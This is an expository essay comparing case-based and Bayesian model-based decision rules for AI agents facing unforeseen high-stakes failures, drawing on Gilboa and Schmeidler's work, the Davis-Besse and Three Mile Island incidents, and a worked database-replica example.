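# Case-based and model-based decision rules for AI agents facing novel high-stakes failures

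## An unpredicted failure that resembles past ones

Decision theory is the study of how to choose an act when its result is uncertain. Economists and philosophers developed it for people, but it also applies to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by acting on other software, for instance by restarting a server or changing a setting. Sooner or later, an agent in charge of an important system will meet a failure that resembles incidents in its records but that its understanding of the system gave it no reason to expect. It can then be guided by what happened in similar incidents and by what its understanding of the system implies will happen now, but the two may disagree.

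A case-based rule scores each act by its results in similar past cases. A model-based rule scores each act by its expected utility over competing descriptions of the world. A hybrid rule uses both rules and can shift weight between them. *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995) formalizes the case-based rule, and much of its vocabulary also applies to the other two.

### The parts of a decision problem

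A decision problem starts with circumstances the agent does not control, such as an alarm and a set of readings. Acts are what the agent can do in response. Each act leads to a result, and utility is the number that measures how good or bad that result is. It helps to distinguish results from their utilities. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, use the example of a financial crisis, which brings a high payoff to someone with a contrarian strategy and bankruptcy to someone with a risky one. Likewise, a server losing its last minute of data is a result, and its utility depends on whether the data were payments or page views.

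A case is a record of one past problem, the act chosen in it and the result. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, write it as a triple (*q*, *a*, *r*), and an agent's memory is a finite set of such triples. The triple doesn't include the results other acts would have had. An agent that restarted a server and saw it recover has a case about restarting but none about waiting, even though the server might have recovered without the restart.

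For each new problem, a case-based rule gives every past case a similarity weight, a non-negative number that sets how much the case counts. These weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the zero point of the utility scale the aspiration level and describe it as a neutral result, one that makes the decision maker neither sad nor happy. Past results above it count in favor of an act, and past results below it count against. Adding a constant to every utility moves results relative to this zero point, so it can change which act a case-based rule recommends, but it never changes the ranking under a rule that averages utilities by probability.

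A model is a description of the world that gives a probability to each result of each act. Gilboa and colleagues call this a "theory" and treat it as a function that takes the past cases, the new problem and an act, and returns a probability for every possible result. An agent will usually hold several models without knowing which is true. A model's prior probability is how much the agent believed it before seeing the present evidence, and its likelihood is the probability that the model gave to that evidence. For example, a disk fault may have a high prior probability because disk faults are common, but a low likelihood because they almost never produce the symptoms now on the screen.

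### Surprise and misspecification

A surprise is an observation that was very unlikely under every model the agent holds. The cutoff for "very unlikely" is a matter of choice. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012), the agent updates by Bayes' rule on news whose probability was above a threshold, and reconsiders its prior when the probability was below it. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) uses "surprise" only for events of probability zero.

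Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products. If every likelihood is zero, the sum is zero and the formula gives no answer, so the agent needs another procedure. Dominiak and colleagues supply one, in which the agent goes down a ranked list of fallback beliefs until it reaches one consistent with the event. If every likelihood is tiny but not zero, the formula returns a normal-looking set of probabilities. This is arguably more dangerous for an automated agent, because nothing in the arithmetic forces it to stop.

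A surprise does not prove that the agent's models are misspecified, meaning that none of them is true, though. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, even under the true model. A low probability is evidence of misspecification only if the models normally assign much higher probabilities to observations described in the same detail.

Gilboa and colleagues describe how one person responded to such a moment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the New York Stock Exchange closed for several days. Shortly before it reopened, a prominent market analyst predicted that the Dow Jones index would fall seven percent, based on how it had moved after earlier attacks on the United States, chiefly Pearl Harbor. A week earlier, the analyst would probably have relied on general theories of how prices move, but all of those would have given an attack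 like this one almost no probability.

The forecast was quite accurate. Gilboa and colleagues add that this may be because other analysts had the same past cases in mind. Stock prices depend on what traders believe, so a widely shared analogy can partly make itself true, whereas remembering an old breakdown does not make a newly broken machine resemble it. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence that people are right to switch from models to cases after a surprise, though it is decent evidence that they do switch.

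### Three ways for a failure to be new

The mildest kind of novelty is a known failure in a new setting. For example, a disk fills up on a type of server that the agent has never managed. The agent's model of full disks is sound, but it doesn't know details such as how long this server can keep running without free space. Past cases from other servers are useful to the extent that those details are similar on this one.

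A new combination of known causes is harder. Suppose a disk has become slow while a network link is dropping messages. The agent has one model for slow disks and another for bad links. Each model covers only its own fault, so it gives the joint symptoms a low probability. Someone could in principle combine the two models, but causes interact. A remedy that is safe for either fault alone may do damage when both are present, and averaging the two models' predictions would not reveal this.

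The failure may also have a cause that none of the agent's models includes, such as a bug in the software that compares copies of the data. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot help in this case, because it only moves probability among the models on the agent's list, and a missing model receives none however much evidence comes in. Case-based rules are partly motivated by situations like this, since they use a list of past incidents, which can be compiled without specifying the possible states of the world or their probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* offers such a rule as an alternative to expected utility for problems in which those states and probabilities are neither given nor easy to construct.

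When it must choose, an agent often cannot tell which kind of novel failure it faces, because a combination of two familiar faults and a wholly unknown fault can both produce symptoms to which every model assigned a low probability. Whether the models predicted a failure also doesn't determine whether the agent's memory contains a similar case. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a problem so unlike anything before it that every past case has zero similarity, so the agent has only its models to rely on. The choice between case-based and model-based rules matters most in the opposite situation, when the models did badly but memory contains a similar case.

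### Why trial and error is no answer

If mistakes did little harm, the agent could try an act and see what happens. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention an earlier result of theirs that a case-based chooser that adjusts its aspiration level in a suitable way will eventually choose optimally in a problem that repeats. But the result is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the damage along the way.

Stakes are high when the possible loss is large, when it is lopsided (much bigger than the possible gain), and when it is irreversible (it cannot be undone or compensated for later). Lopsidedness alone makes it risky to learn by experiment. An act that yields +10 when it goes well and -100 when it goes badly breaks even if it goes badly once in eleven tries. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, an agent needs 32 independent tries without one bad result. Few agents will have 32 close precedents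 for a rare failure, and an agent that sets out to collect them has a good chance of incurring the -100 first. If that loss is also permanent, the agent learns about the risk too late to benefit.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial nuclear power plant, had a close precedent eighteen months earlier. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident traced the connection in its 1979 report.

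Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both plants. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve at its top opens when the pressure gets too high and should then close. On September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the valve stuck open. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators took the rising level to mean that the system had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about twenty minutes, they shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and there was no serious damage.

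The manufacturer and the federal regulator both investigated, but neither told the other utilities what operators should do if it happened again. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer responsible for analyzing emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote an internal memo calling for new instructions on when operators could safely cut back the pumps. Dunn thought the same sequence at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Colleagues worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, and the question was still open a year later.

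On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running near full power when its main feedwater pumps stopped. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. A control room light showed that the valve had been signaled to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The pressure again fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators again cut back the emergency water. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Later inspection showed that about half of the core had melted, and the cleanup lasted until 1993.

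This failure only partly supports relying on memory over models. A relevant case existed, but it was in the files of the regulator and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which already knew of this kind of failure from elsewhere. The operators on shift did not have the case. Their training had taught them that a high water level in the pressurizer meant enough water everywhere, so their picture of the plant did not allow for the pattern they saw.

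As a bare triple, the Davis-Besse case consists of a problem (falling pressure with a rising water level), an act (cutting back the pumps) and a result (no serious damage). An agent that scored acts by past results alone would have found no reason in this case to avoid cutting back the pumps, and perhaps a reason to do it. Dunn recognized the danger only by asking what the same events would have done at full power, which required a physical model of the reactor.

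### A database whose copies disagree

This small example uses fictional numbers so that the rules can be compared exactly. An AI agent looks after a database that keeps copies of its data, called replicas, on different machines. One replica, the primary, accepts new data and passes it on to the others. The agent notices that the replicas no longer hold the same data. It can make another replica the primary (fail over), restart the current primary, or stop the database from accepting new data (freeze writes) and call a person.

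The agent has six cases in memory. Its two models are a disk fault on the primary and a network partition, in which all the machines are running but some cannot reach each other. It considered the two equally probable before it saw the symptoms.

| | Past cases (similarity, utility) | Utility if disk fault | Utility if network partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over | (0.8, -100), (0.3, +10), (0.3, +10) | +10 | +8 |
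| Restart | (0.5, +6), (0.2, -5) | -20 | +5 |
| Freeze writes and call a person | (0.4, -2) | -2 | -2 |
| Prior probability of the model | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability the model gave to the symptoms | | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Each pair in the second column represents one past incident. The -100 is for an incident in which the new primary turned out to lack recent data, and the company lost that data permanently. The -2 for freezing is the utility of a short interruption. Each number in the model columns is the act's expected utility if that model is true, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability.

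The last row goes slightly beyond the basic theory. In their main formulation, Gilboa and colleagues have models predict the results of acts but not the problems that arise. They note that one could easily let models predict the circumstances too and penalize them for predicting badly, as the example does. Both probabilities count as low because each model assigns far more probability to the symptoms of an ordinary disk fault or an ordinary partition.

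The agent did not predict this failure and does not know what caused it. The disk and the network may both be at fault, or the cause may be something that neither model describes. Failing over has a clearly positive expected utility under both models, but it destroyed data in the past incident most similar to this one.

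## Choosing by similarity to past cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced their case-based rule in 1995 and developed it in a book in 2001. They had human choices in mind, though Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the decision maker could also be a computer program. In its basic form, the rule gives each act *a* in a new problem *p* the score

U(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*)

The sum runs over every case (*q*, *a*, *r*) in memory in which someone chose *a*. The similarity weight *s*(*p*, *q*) determines how much the old problem *q* counts for the new problem *p*, and *u*(*r*) is the utility of the result. The agent chooses the act with the highest score.

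In the database example, three of the six cases involve failing over. The data loss contributes 0.8 × -100 = -80, and the two successes contribute 0.3 × 10 = 3 each, so failing over scores -74. Restarting the primary scores 0.5 × 6 - 0.2 × 5 = 2. Freezing writes has a single case and scores 0.4 × -2 = -0.8, so the agent restarts the primary.

### What the agent needs to know

To reach this answer, the agent needed utilities only for results that had already happened. It didn't list possible causes of the failure, assign probabilities, or consider what failing over would have done in the incidents where someone restarted instead. An expected-utility calculation requires a result for every act in every possible state of the world, including many results that nobody has experienced. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that an expected-utility agent learns by observing what cannot happen, while a case-based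 agent learns by observing what can.

They recommend expected utility when the probabilities are known, and point to extensions of expected utility when the possible states are clear but their probabilities are not. They reserve the case-based rule for problems where even the possible states are unclear, a condition they call "structural ignorance". The database agent is close to this condition because it has a list of two faults and good reason to think the list is incomplete.

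The agent needs the similarity weights. Only their ratios matter, so a case with a weight of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with 0.4, and doubling every weight would not change the agent's choice. The weights also reflect recall, because Gilboa and Schmeidler assign zero similarity to a past problem that doesn't come to mind, even if the person would call it similar when reminded of it. For an AI agent, a search that misses the relevant incident therefore does the same harm as judging the incident irrelevant. Deciding where the weights should come from is a separate, hard problem.

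### What the axioms require

It isn't obvious why an agent should multiply similarity by utility and add up the products, so Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the formula with axioms, which are conditions on how an agent ranks acts. The agent must be able to rank acts under its actual memory and also under imaginary memories that repeat the same cases any number of times. This is already a strong assumption. Gilboa and Schmeidler admit that it is unclear what it would mean, for example, for the Vietnam War to have happened five times.

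The ranking axiom requires that, under any memory, the agent can compare all acts and its preferences never form a cycle. The combination axiom requires that if two separate sets of cases each favor act *a* over act *b*, the merged set does too. The Archimedean axiom requires that if one set of cases favors *a* over *b*, enough repetitions of it will outweigh any other set. The diversity axiom requires that for any ordering of any four acts, some memory would make the agent rank them in that order.

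An agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it ranked acts by their total support, with each case contributing a fixed positive or negative amount to each act. The basic rule also requires that the comparison of two acts depend only on the cases in which someone chose one of them. If the utilities are also known, the support from each case is the product of similarity and utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the combination axiom with a patient who consults two physicians. The physicians apply the same method to different past patients and recommend the same treatment, so the patient has little reason to insist that they pool their records. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that consults the incident logs of two companies. But the axiom can fail, for instance when each log alone is too small to justify abandoning a default but the two together are large enough. Gilboa and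 Schmeidler think its most important failure arises when an agent learns the similarity weights from the cases, because merging the logs then changes the weights.

The Archimedean axiom is the most worrying one when stakes are high, because it implies that enough small successes outweigh even the worst failure. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, describe a voter who will never support a candidate convicted of embezzlement, however well the candidate has otherwise performed. They call this preference quite reasonable, but the axiom rules it out. In the database example, each success at failing over adds 3 to the score, so with 28 such successes instead of the two in memory, failing over would score +4 and beat restarting.

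Expected utility theory has a similar axiom, so case-based rules aren't alone in letting many small gains outweigh a disaster. But in an expected-utility calculation, past successes favor failing over only to the extent that they are evidence that data loss is unlikely this time, while the case-based sum counts them against the -80 whether or not they have any bearing on the danger.

One way to avoid this is to judge each act only by its most similar case. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this rule violates the Archimedean axiom. In the example, failing over would score -100 however many remotely similar successes the memory held. The rule would also ignore any number of disasters if a single success were slightly more similar, so it isn't cautious.

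### Sums and averages

The main alternative to the sum is the similarity-weighted average, in which the agent divides each act's sum by the total similarity of that act's cases. For the database, the two give the same ranking:

| | Sum | Total similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over | -74 | 1.4 | -52.9 |
| Restart | +2 | 0.7 | +2.9 |
| Freeze writes and call a person | -0.8 | 0.4 | -2 |

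Summing and averaging past results can rank acts differently when some acts have much longer records than others. Gilboa and Schmeidler imagine one act with ten past results of 1 and another with two past results of 4, all from problems equally similar to the current one. If each case has a weight of 1, the sums are 10 and 8, so summing favors the first act only because it has more cases. The averages are 1 and 4, so averaging favors the second.

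For an agent that manages risk, the same effect is more worrying when utilities are negative. In the example, freezing writes is the safe act, but its utility is always slightly negative. Suppose the agent's memory held 93 cases of it instead of one, all with similarity 0.4 and utility -2. Its sum would be -74.4, slightly worse than the -74 for failing over, which destroyed data, although its average would still be -2. The sum therefore makes a safe procedure look worse the more consistently an organization uses it.

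The average has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how remote the evidence is. If the only case of failing over were a success with similarity 0.01, its average would be +10 and the agent would fail over. Under the sum, the same case would contribute only 0.1. The average also jumps at zero similarity, since a lone case counts in full at any positive similarity but not at all at zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore find the average more plausible when very similar problems recur, and less convincing when memory holds only remotely related ones. An agent facing a novel failure usually has only remotely related cases in memory.

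Averages also violate the combination axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler show this with a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of two data sets reverses when they are merged. In one set, coin *a* lands heads in 110 of 1,000 tosses and coin *b* in 10 of 100. In the other, *a* lands heads in 90 of 100 tosses and *b* in 800 of 1,000. Someone betting on heads would prefer *a* in each set (11% to 10%, and 90% to 80%) but *b* in the merged data (74% to 18%). Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that such data probably come from two different tossing machines, and that the description of each case should include the machine. This is sound advice for incident logs too, but someone has to notice that the machine matters.

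### Aspiration levels and untried acts

If memory contains no case of an act, the act scores zero because there is nothing to add up. Zero is also the aspiration level, so an untried act gets the same score as one whose results have all been neutral.

This makes the agent a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for someone who settles for a good enough option. The agent sticks with an act once it scores above zero, and tries something new when every act it has tried scores below zero. Raising the aspiration level therefore encourages exploration. It can also correct the sum's bias toward long, mediocre records. In the example with ten results of 1 and two results of 4, an aspiration level of 2 changes the sums to -10 and +4.

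The same mechanism can be dangerous. Suppose the database agent had a fourth option that nobody had tried, restoring all the replicas from last night's backup. Restoring would score 0 because it has no record, which already beats the -0.8 for freezing writes, an act known to do slight harm. If the aspiration level then rises from 0 to 3, the score for restarting drops to 0.5 × 3 - 0.2 × 8 = -0.1, and the agent restores from backup even though it has learned nothing about that act. With an aspiration level of -10, restarting scores 9 and freezing scores 3.2, while the untried act still scores 0. A low aspiration level is therefore safer when a mistake could be irreversible, although it also favors acts with long records.

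Gilboa and Schmeidler agree that an automatic zero is implausible. Someone who is choosing between two houses, one of them in a neighborhood where they used to live, will not treat both as equally unknown. Their remedy is to let cases of similar acts count as well:

U′(*a*) = Σ *s*((*p*, *a*), (*q*, *b*)) × *u*(*r*)

This sum runs over every case (*q*, *b*, *r*) in memory, whichever act *b* was chosen. The similarity weight measures how closely the present problem and the act under consideration, taken as a pair, resemble the past problem and the act taken then. Comparing problems and acts separately would not be enough. For example, driving on the left in New York is arguably more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left in London, because both mean driving against traffic.

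Restoring from backup resembles failing over, because both can replace current data with an older copy. If the agent gives each failover case half its usual weight when it considers restoring, which it has never tried, restoring scores -37 instead of 0, and no plausible change in the aspiration level would make it attractive. This protection depends on how well the agent judges the similarity between the two acts. An agent that grouped acts by the commands they use, instead of by their effect on the data, might miss the resemblance.

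A further version also considers how similar the results are. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe someone who has used only soft-drink machines but expects a sandwich machine to drop a sandwich, although no machine has ever given them one. This version also handles asymmetric inferences. A seller who fails to sell a product at $10 can safely conclude that it would not have sold at $12, but a sale at $10 is much weaker evidence about whether it would have sold at $12.

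### Learning from repeated choices

The claim that a case-based agent eventually learns to choose well comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* (1996). They study an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each time the agent tries an act, the utility is drawn independently from that act's fixed distribution, which has a finite mean and variance. The agent uses the sum and treats every past round as equally similar.

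After each round, the agent moves its aspiration level toward the best average that any act has achieved so far:

new level = α × old level + (1 - α) × best average so far

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler call such an agent "realistic". It must also be "ambitious", meaning that it either starts with a very high aspiration level or sets the level above the best average by a fixed amount in certain rounds, which become rarer over time but never stop.

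If the agent's starting level is high enough, then with a probability as close to one as desired, the share of its choices that go to the acts with the highest expected utility tends to 100%. The level required depends on the unknown distributions. With repeated boosts, the share tends to 100% with probability one, whatever the distributions and the starting level.

The mechanism is easiest to see when each act always gives the same result. At first, every act falls short of the high aspiration level. Each time the agent chooses an act, that act's total gets worse, so the agent rotates through all of them. As it does, the aspiration level falls toward the result of the best act. That act soon falls short by almost nothing, and the agent chooses it nearly every time. The aspiration level must both start high and adjust, because an agent that adjusts but starts low can settle forever on whichever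 act it tried first, and one that starts high but never adjusts goes on choosing almost at random.

This is little help to an agent for which one error is fatal. The agent learns which act is best by trying the bad ones often enough for their average results to settle near their true means. The database agent would have to lose data permanently several more times. Even if the share of bad choices tends to zero, their number can grow without limit. The theorems also assume that another round with the same odds always follows, but an irreversible loss may end the sequence or change the problem.

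The theorems also require acts to be unrelated. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* (Guerdjikova, 2008) shows that the result generally fails when acts resemble one another. With a concave similarity function, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the extremes of the available range. Changing the shape of the similarity function and the rule for adjusting aspirations restores the result. But similarity between acts is what made untried acts less dangerous in the previous section, so an agent can't assume it has both that protection and the original guarantee.

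### From similar cases to probabilities

An agent can also use similarity to form beliefs, then choose by expected utility. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity‐Weighted Frequencies*, start from a condition much like the combination axiom. If one database leads someone to put the chance of rain at 20% and another leads them to put it at 40%, the merged database should lead them to a figure in between. Under this condition and some milder ones, the person's probabilities must be a similarity-weighted average of those that each case would suggest alone. Wang (2019), in a paper with the same title, extended the theorem to situations in which several cases suggest the same probabilities.

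Suppose the database agent forms such beliefs separately for each act, counting each case as evidence for the result that occurred in it. Failing over then has a 0.8 / 1.4 = 57% chance of losing data and a 43% chance of success. Restarting has a 71% chance of yielding +6 and a 29% chance of yielding -5. The expected utilities are -52.9 and +2.9, the same as the averages in the table. The averaged rule therefore calculates expected utility, using frequencies from similar cases as probabilities.

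Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that all probabilities depend on similarity. A patient who asks a doctor how often an operation succeeds wants to know about patients of a similar age and condition, not everyone who has had the operation. If the doctor defines "similar" too narrowly, no patients are left. Even counting coin tosses requires judging that the tosses took place under similar enough conditions.

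This is a good argument that case-based reasoning is respectable, but it doesn't make the resulting probabilities reliable. The agent has only one case of freezing writes, so it is certain that the result will be -2. The case's low similarity of 0.4 makes no difference because it cancels out in the division. *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* allows for less certainty by deriving a set of probability distributions from the cases instead of a single one. A cautious agent could then prepare for the worst distribution in the set.

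### Cautious variants

Possibility theory departs further from averaging. It grades each result from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely plausible), and the grades need not add up to one. Brzostowski and Kowalczyk (2012), in *Efficient algorithm for estimation of qualitative expected utility in possibilistic case-based reasoning*, build on work by Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and colleagues. In their case-based version, a result's grade comes from the most similar past case that supports it. They argue that this suits agents with few past cases, because estimating probabilities would require much more data.

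An agent can then use a pessimistic or an optimistic criterion. Both require utilities between 0 and 1, so -100 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1, with the other utilities spaced evenly between them. To score an act pessimistically, the agent takes the larger of the utility and one minus the similarity for each past case of that act. The act's score is the smallest of these values. A bad result therefore lowers the score only if it came from a similar problem.

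On this measure, failing over scores 0.20, restarting 0.86 and freezing writes 0.89, so the agent freezes writes and calls a person. Neither the sum nor the average selects this action. The optimistic criterion takes the smaller of similarity and utility for each case, then scores each action by the largest of these values. Failing over scores 0.3, restarting 0.5 and freezing writes 0.4, so the agent restarts. Brzostowski and Kowalczyk use the optimistic criterion to select negotiating partners, where a failed attempt usually does less harm than losing data.

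The pessimistic criterion avoids two of the problems above, because a thousand successes would not raise the score for failing over and a thousand routine uses would not lower the score for freezing. But it ranks freezing only slightly above restarting, and that order depends on the utility scale, because the agent compares similarities directly with utilities. A scale that put -2 and -5 below 0.6, and +6 above it, would reverse the order. A single bad case can also determine the choice, even if the record is wrong or the result was a fluke.

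### Tests on people

Two sets of laboratory experiments have tested whether people choose this way. In *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making* (2015), Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson asked participants to make decisions for a monopolist they knew very little about. Participants saw a history of past cases, described by features that made some markets look more alike than others. The four groups differed in whether participants received information about the current market and whether they learned their profits immediately. The choices gave some support to case-based decision theory, particularly among participants who did not learn their profits immediately.

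*Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko, Kothiyal and Wakker, 2017) introduced a way to measure similarity weights from people's choices without assuming a formula for the weights. The method was tested in two experiments on real estate investments. People's choices matched the predictions of case-based decision theory, except that they violated the assumption that each case's contribution is independent of the other cases in memory.

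Both studies are evidence about how people choose, but neither shows that people choose well this way. The effect of feedback does fit the theory's intended use. People who have recent results of their own presumably need analogies less, and an agent facing a rare failure has no such results.

### Why an act worked

One objection to the case-based rule is that it leaves out why an act worked. Suppose the agent finds that one replica has every recent change, unlike the new primary in the failover that lost data. An engineer would conclude that failing over to that replica can't cause the same loss. The agent can account for this only by lowering the past case's similarity weight, which would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.04 before failing over had a higher sum than restarting. The agent must understand what caused the loss to know that such a large drop is justified.

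Gilboa and Schmeidler draw partly on David Hume, who argued that no number of observations can prove a general rule. They hold that people can know cases but can only conjecture the rules that explain them, though they concede that even the description of a case may depend on theory. Their argument is still somewhat persuasive after a surprise, when the available explanations have just failed.

Their other answer is to add hypothetical cases. They describe a driver who takes road A to the airport, learns on the way that road B is closed, and arrives on time. The driver can store a second, hypothetical case of taking road B and arriving late. Bert Dunn's worry about Davis-Besse amounts to such a case, and if an agent had stored it, it would have counted heavily against cutting back the pumps.

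But Dunn arrived at it through physics, so this answer puts the results of a model into the memory. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that if the agent stores one hypothetical case for every combination of state and act, and uses the probability of each state as the similarity weight, the case-based sum becomes expected utility. Akihiko Matsui later proved an equivalence between the two theories without using hypothetical cases.

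The objection weakens recommendations more than warnings. A past disaster shows that an act can go that badly, so the agent can heed it without knowing the cause. A past success gives much less assurance when the cause may be different this time.

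## Choosing by probability over competing models

Under a model-based rule, the agent starts from possible explanations instead of past incidents and averages their predictions, weighting each by the explanation's probability. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2016) gives the example of a 70-year-old smoker who wants to know the chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. Five medical organizations put it at 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. Someone who trusted all five equally would use the average, 36%.

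### From prior to choice

Let P(*m*) be the prior probability of model *m*, and P(*e* | *m*) its likelihood for the evidence *e*. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior probability, which is how strongly the agent should believe the model after seeing the evidence:

P(*m* | *e*) = P(*m*) × P(*e* | *m*) / Σ P(*m*′) × P(*e* | *m*′)

The sum runs over every model *m*′ on the agent's list. The agent then scores each act by

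V(*a*) = Σ P(*m* | *e*) × U(*a*, *m*)

where U(*a*, *m*) is the expected utility of act *a* if model *m* is true.

In the database example, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 for the disk fault and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for the network partition. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0015, gives posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3.

| | If disk fault (2/3) | If network partition (1/3) | Expected utility |
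|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over | +10 | +8 | +9.3 |
| Restart | -20 | +5 | -11.7 |
| Freeze writes and call a person | -2 | -2 | -2 |

The agent fails over, which is the act with the worst precedent. This ranking reverses the one from the case-based sum, where restarting came first and failing over came last.

Failing over is the best act whether the disk or the network is at fault, so the posterior didn't affect the choice, and finding out which fault is more likely wouldn't change it. The agent would need a reason to doubt both models, but the formula has no term for that doubt.

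### Confidence without fit

Bayes' rule compares models only with one another. If two models have equal priors and the observed symptoms have likelihoods of 0.002 and 0.001 under them, their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. The posteriors would be the same if the likelihoods were 0.2 and 0.1, as they might be for ordinary symptoms. Only the sum in the denominator reflects the bad fit, since it is 0.0015 instead of 0.15, and an agent that keeps only the posteriors discards it.

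More evidence can make the agent more confident in a wrong model. Suppose it takes ten further independent readings, each very improbable under both models but twice as probable under the disk fault. The odds in favor of the disk fault rise from 2:1 to 2,048:1, a posterior probability of 99.95%, although every reading was further evidence that neither model is correct.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example in which an agent considers only two models of a coin, one where it lands heads 20% of the time and one where it lands heads 80% of the time. The coin is fair, so the models are equally wrong. The agent starts with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the agent favors the 80% model by about a million to one. A fair coin produces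 a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

The same thing happens in published research. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reexamined a prominent comparison of nine models of the economy, in which one model had a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled the original data in blocks to create 1,000 new data sets and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of them, one model had a posterior probability above 99%, but five different models reached that level across these data sets.

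For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues trace this overconfidence to three causes: the models approximate the truth in very different ways, they are flexible in ways they don't share, or they underestimate how much the data vary. The danger is greater when all the models are badly wrong, because they can then differ more from one another. Oelrich and colleagues also warn against comparing a few widely separated models, as an agent would if its list contained only a disk fault and a network partition.

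### Where the posterior ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to the posterior as evidence accumulates and none of the models is true. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a particular set of models, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The set can contain more than one model, and the probabilities within it may then never converge. If one of the models is true, the posterior instead converges on that model.

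Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior gathers near the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a list of possible observations *y* with true probabilities P\*(*y*), this divergence is

K(*m*) = Σ P\*(*y*) × ln(P\*(*y*) / P(*y* | *m*))

It is zero for a model that gets every probability right and large for one that gives very little probability to events that often happen.

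With only two models, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the posterior of model 1 after a large number *t* of observations is approximately

1 / (1 + (prior of model 2 / prior of model 1) × e^(-*t* × (K₂ - K₁)))

The divergences affect the posterior only through their difference. Suppose the priors are equal and the agent has made 100 observations. Model 1 then has a posterior of about 99.995% whether the divergences are 0 and 0.1 or 5 and 5.1, even though it is a terrible model in the second case.

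The closest model can be a poor guide to action. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and it wins or loses 1 on each bet. The coin lands heads 90% of the time in one of the agent's models and 40% in the other, and the true figure is 60%. The 40% model has the smaller divergence, so the agent eventually bets on tails every time and loses 0.2 per round on average, whereas it would lose nothing by staying out.

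Rare failures make this problem worse, because the divergence weights each observation by how often it occurs. Suppose a failure accounts for one observation in 10,000, and a model gives it a probability of one in 100 million. That mistake adds only 0.0001 × ln(10,000), or about 0.0009, to the model's divergence. A slight advantage in predicting routine readings would outweigh it. An agent can therefore converge on a model that predicts routine readings very well but is useless when the failure occurs.

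Esponda and colleagues show that which model is closest depends on how often the agent has chosen each act, because different acts produce different observations. New beliefs lead to new acts, which can change the beliefs again, and in some cases this cycle never ends. In *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its posterior and acts as if that model were true. With two acts and misspecified models, they find that the agent's beliefs can settle on the right model, settle on a wrong one, or keep shifting between models.

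### Observations the models rule out

Bayes' rule gives no answer if every model assigned the symptoms zero probability, and much of the theory of misspecification assumes that this doesn't happen. Esponda and colleagues require the agent's models to allow every observation that can occur. Lanzani makes a similar assumption, and lets the agent revise its beliefs in any way after histories whose true probability is zero.

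A single zero can be just as harmful. Suppose the disk-fault model gives the symptoms a probability of zero, because its programmer never imagined them, and the partition model gives them one in a billion. The agent can still calculate a posterior, and it becomes certain of a partition. Programmers can avoid this by giving every observation at least a small probability, but the posterior may then depend mostly on which tiny numbers they happened to choose.

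### Testing a model on its own

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* points out that in some fields, researchers agree that all the models in use are false. Posterior probabilities then only rank these models against each other. To find out whether any of them is good enough, the agent has to compare each model with the evidence directly.

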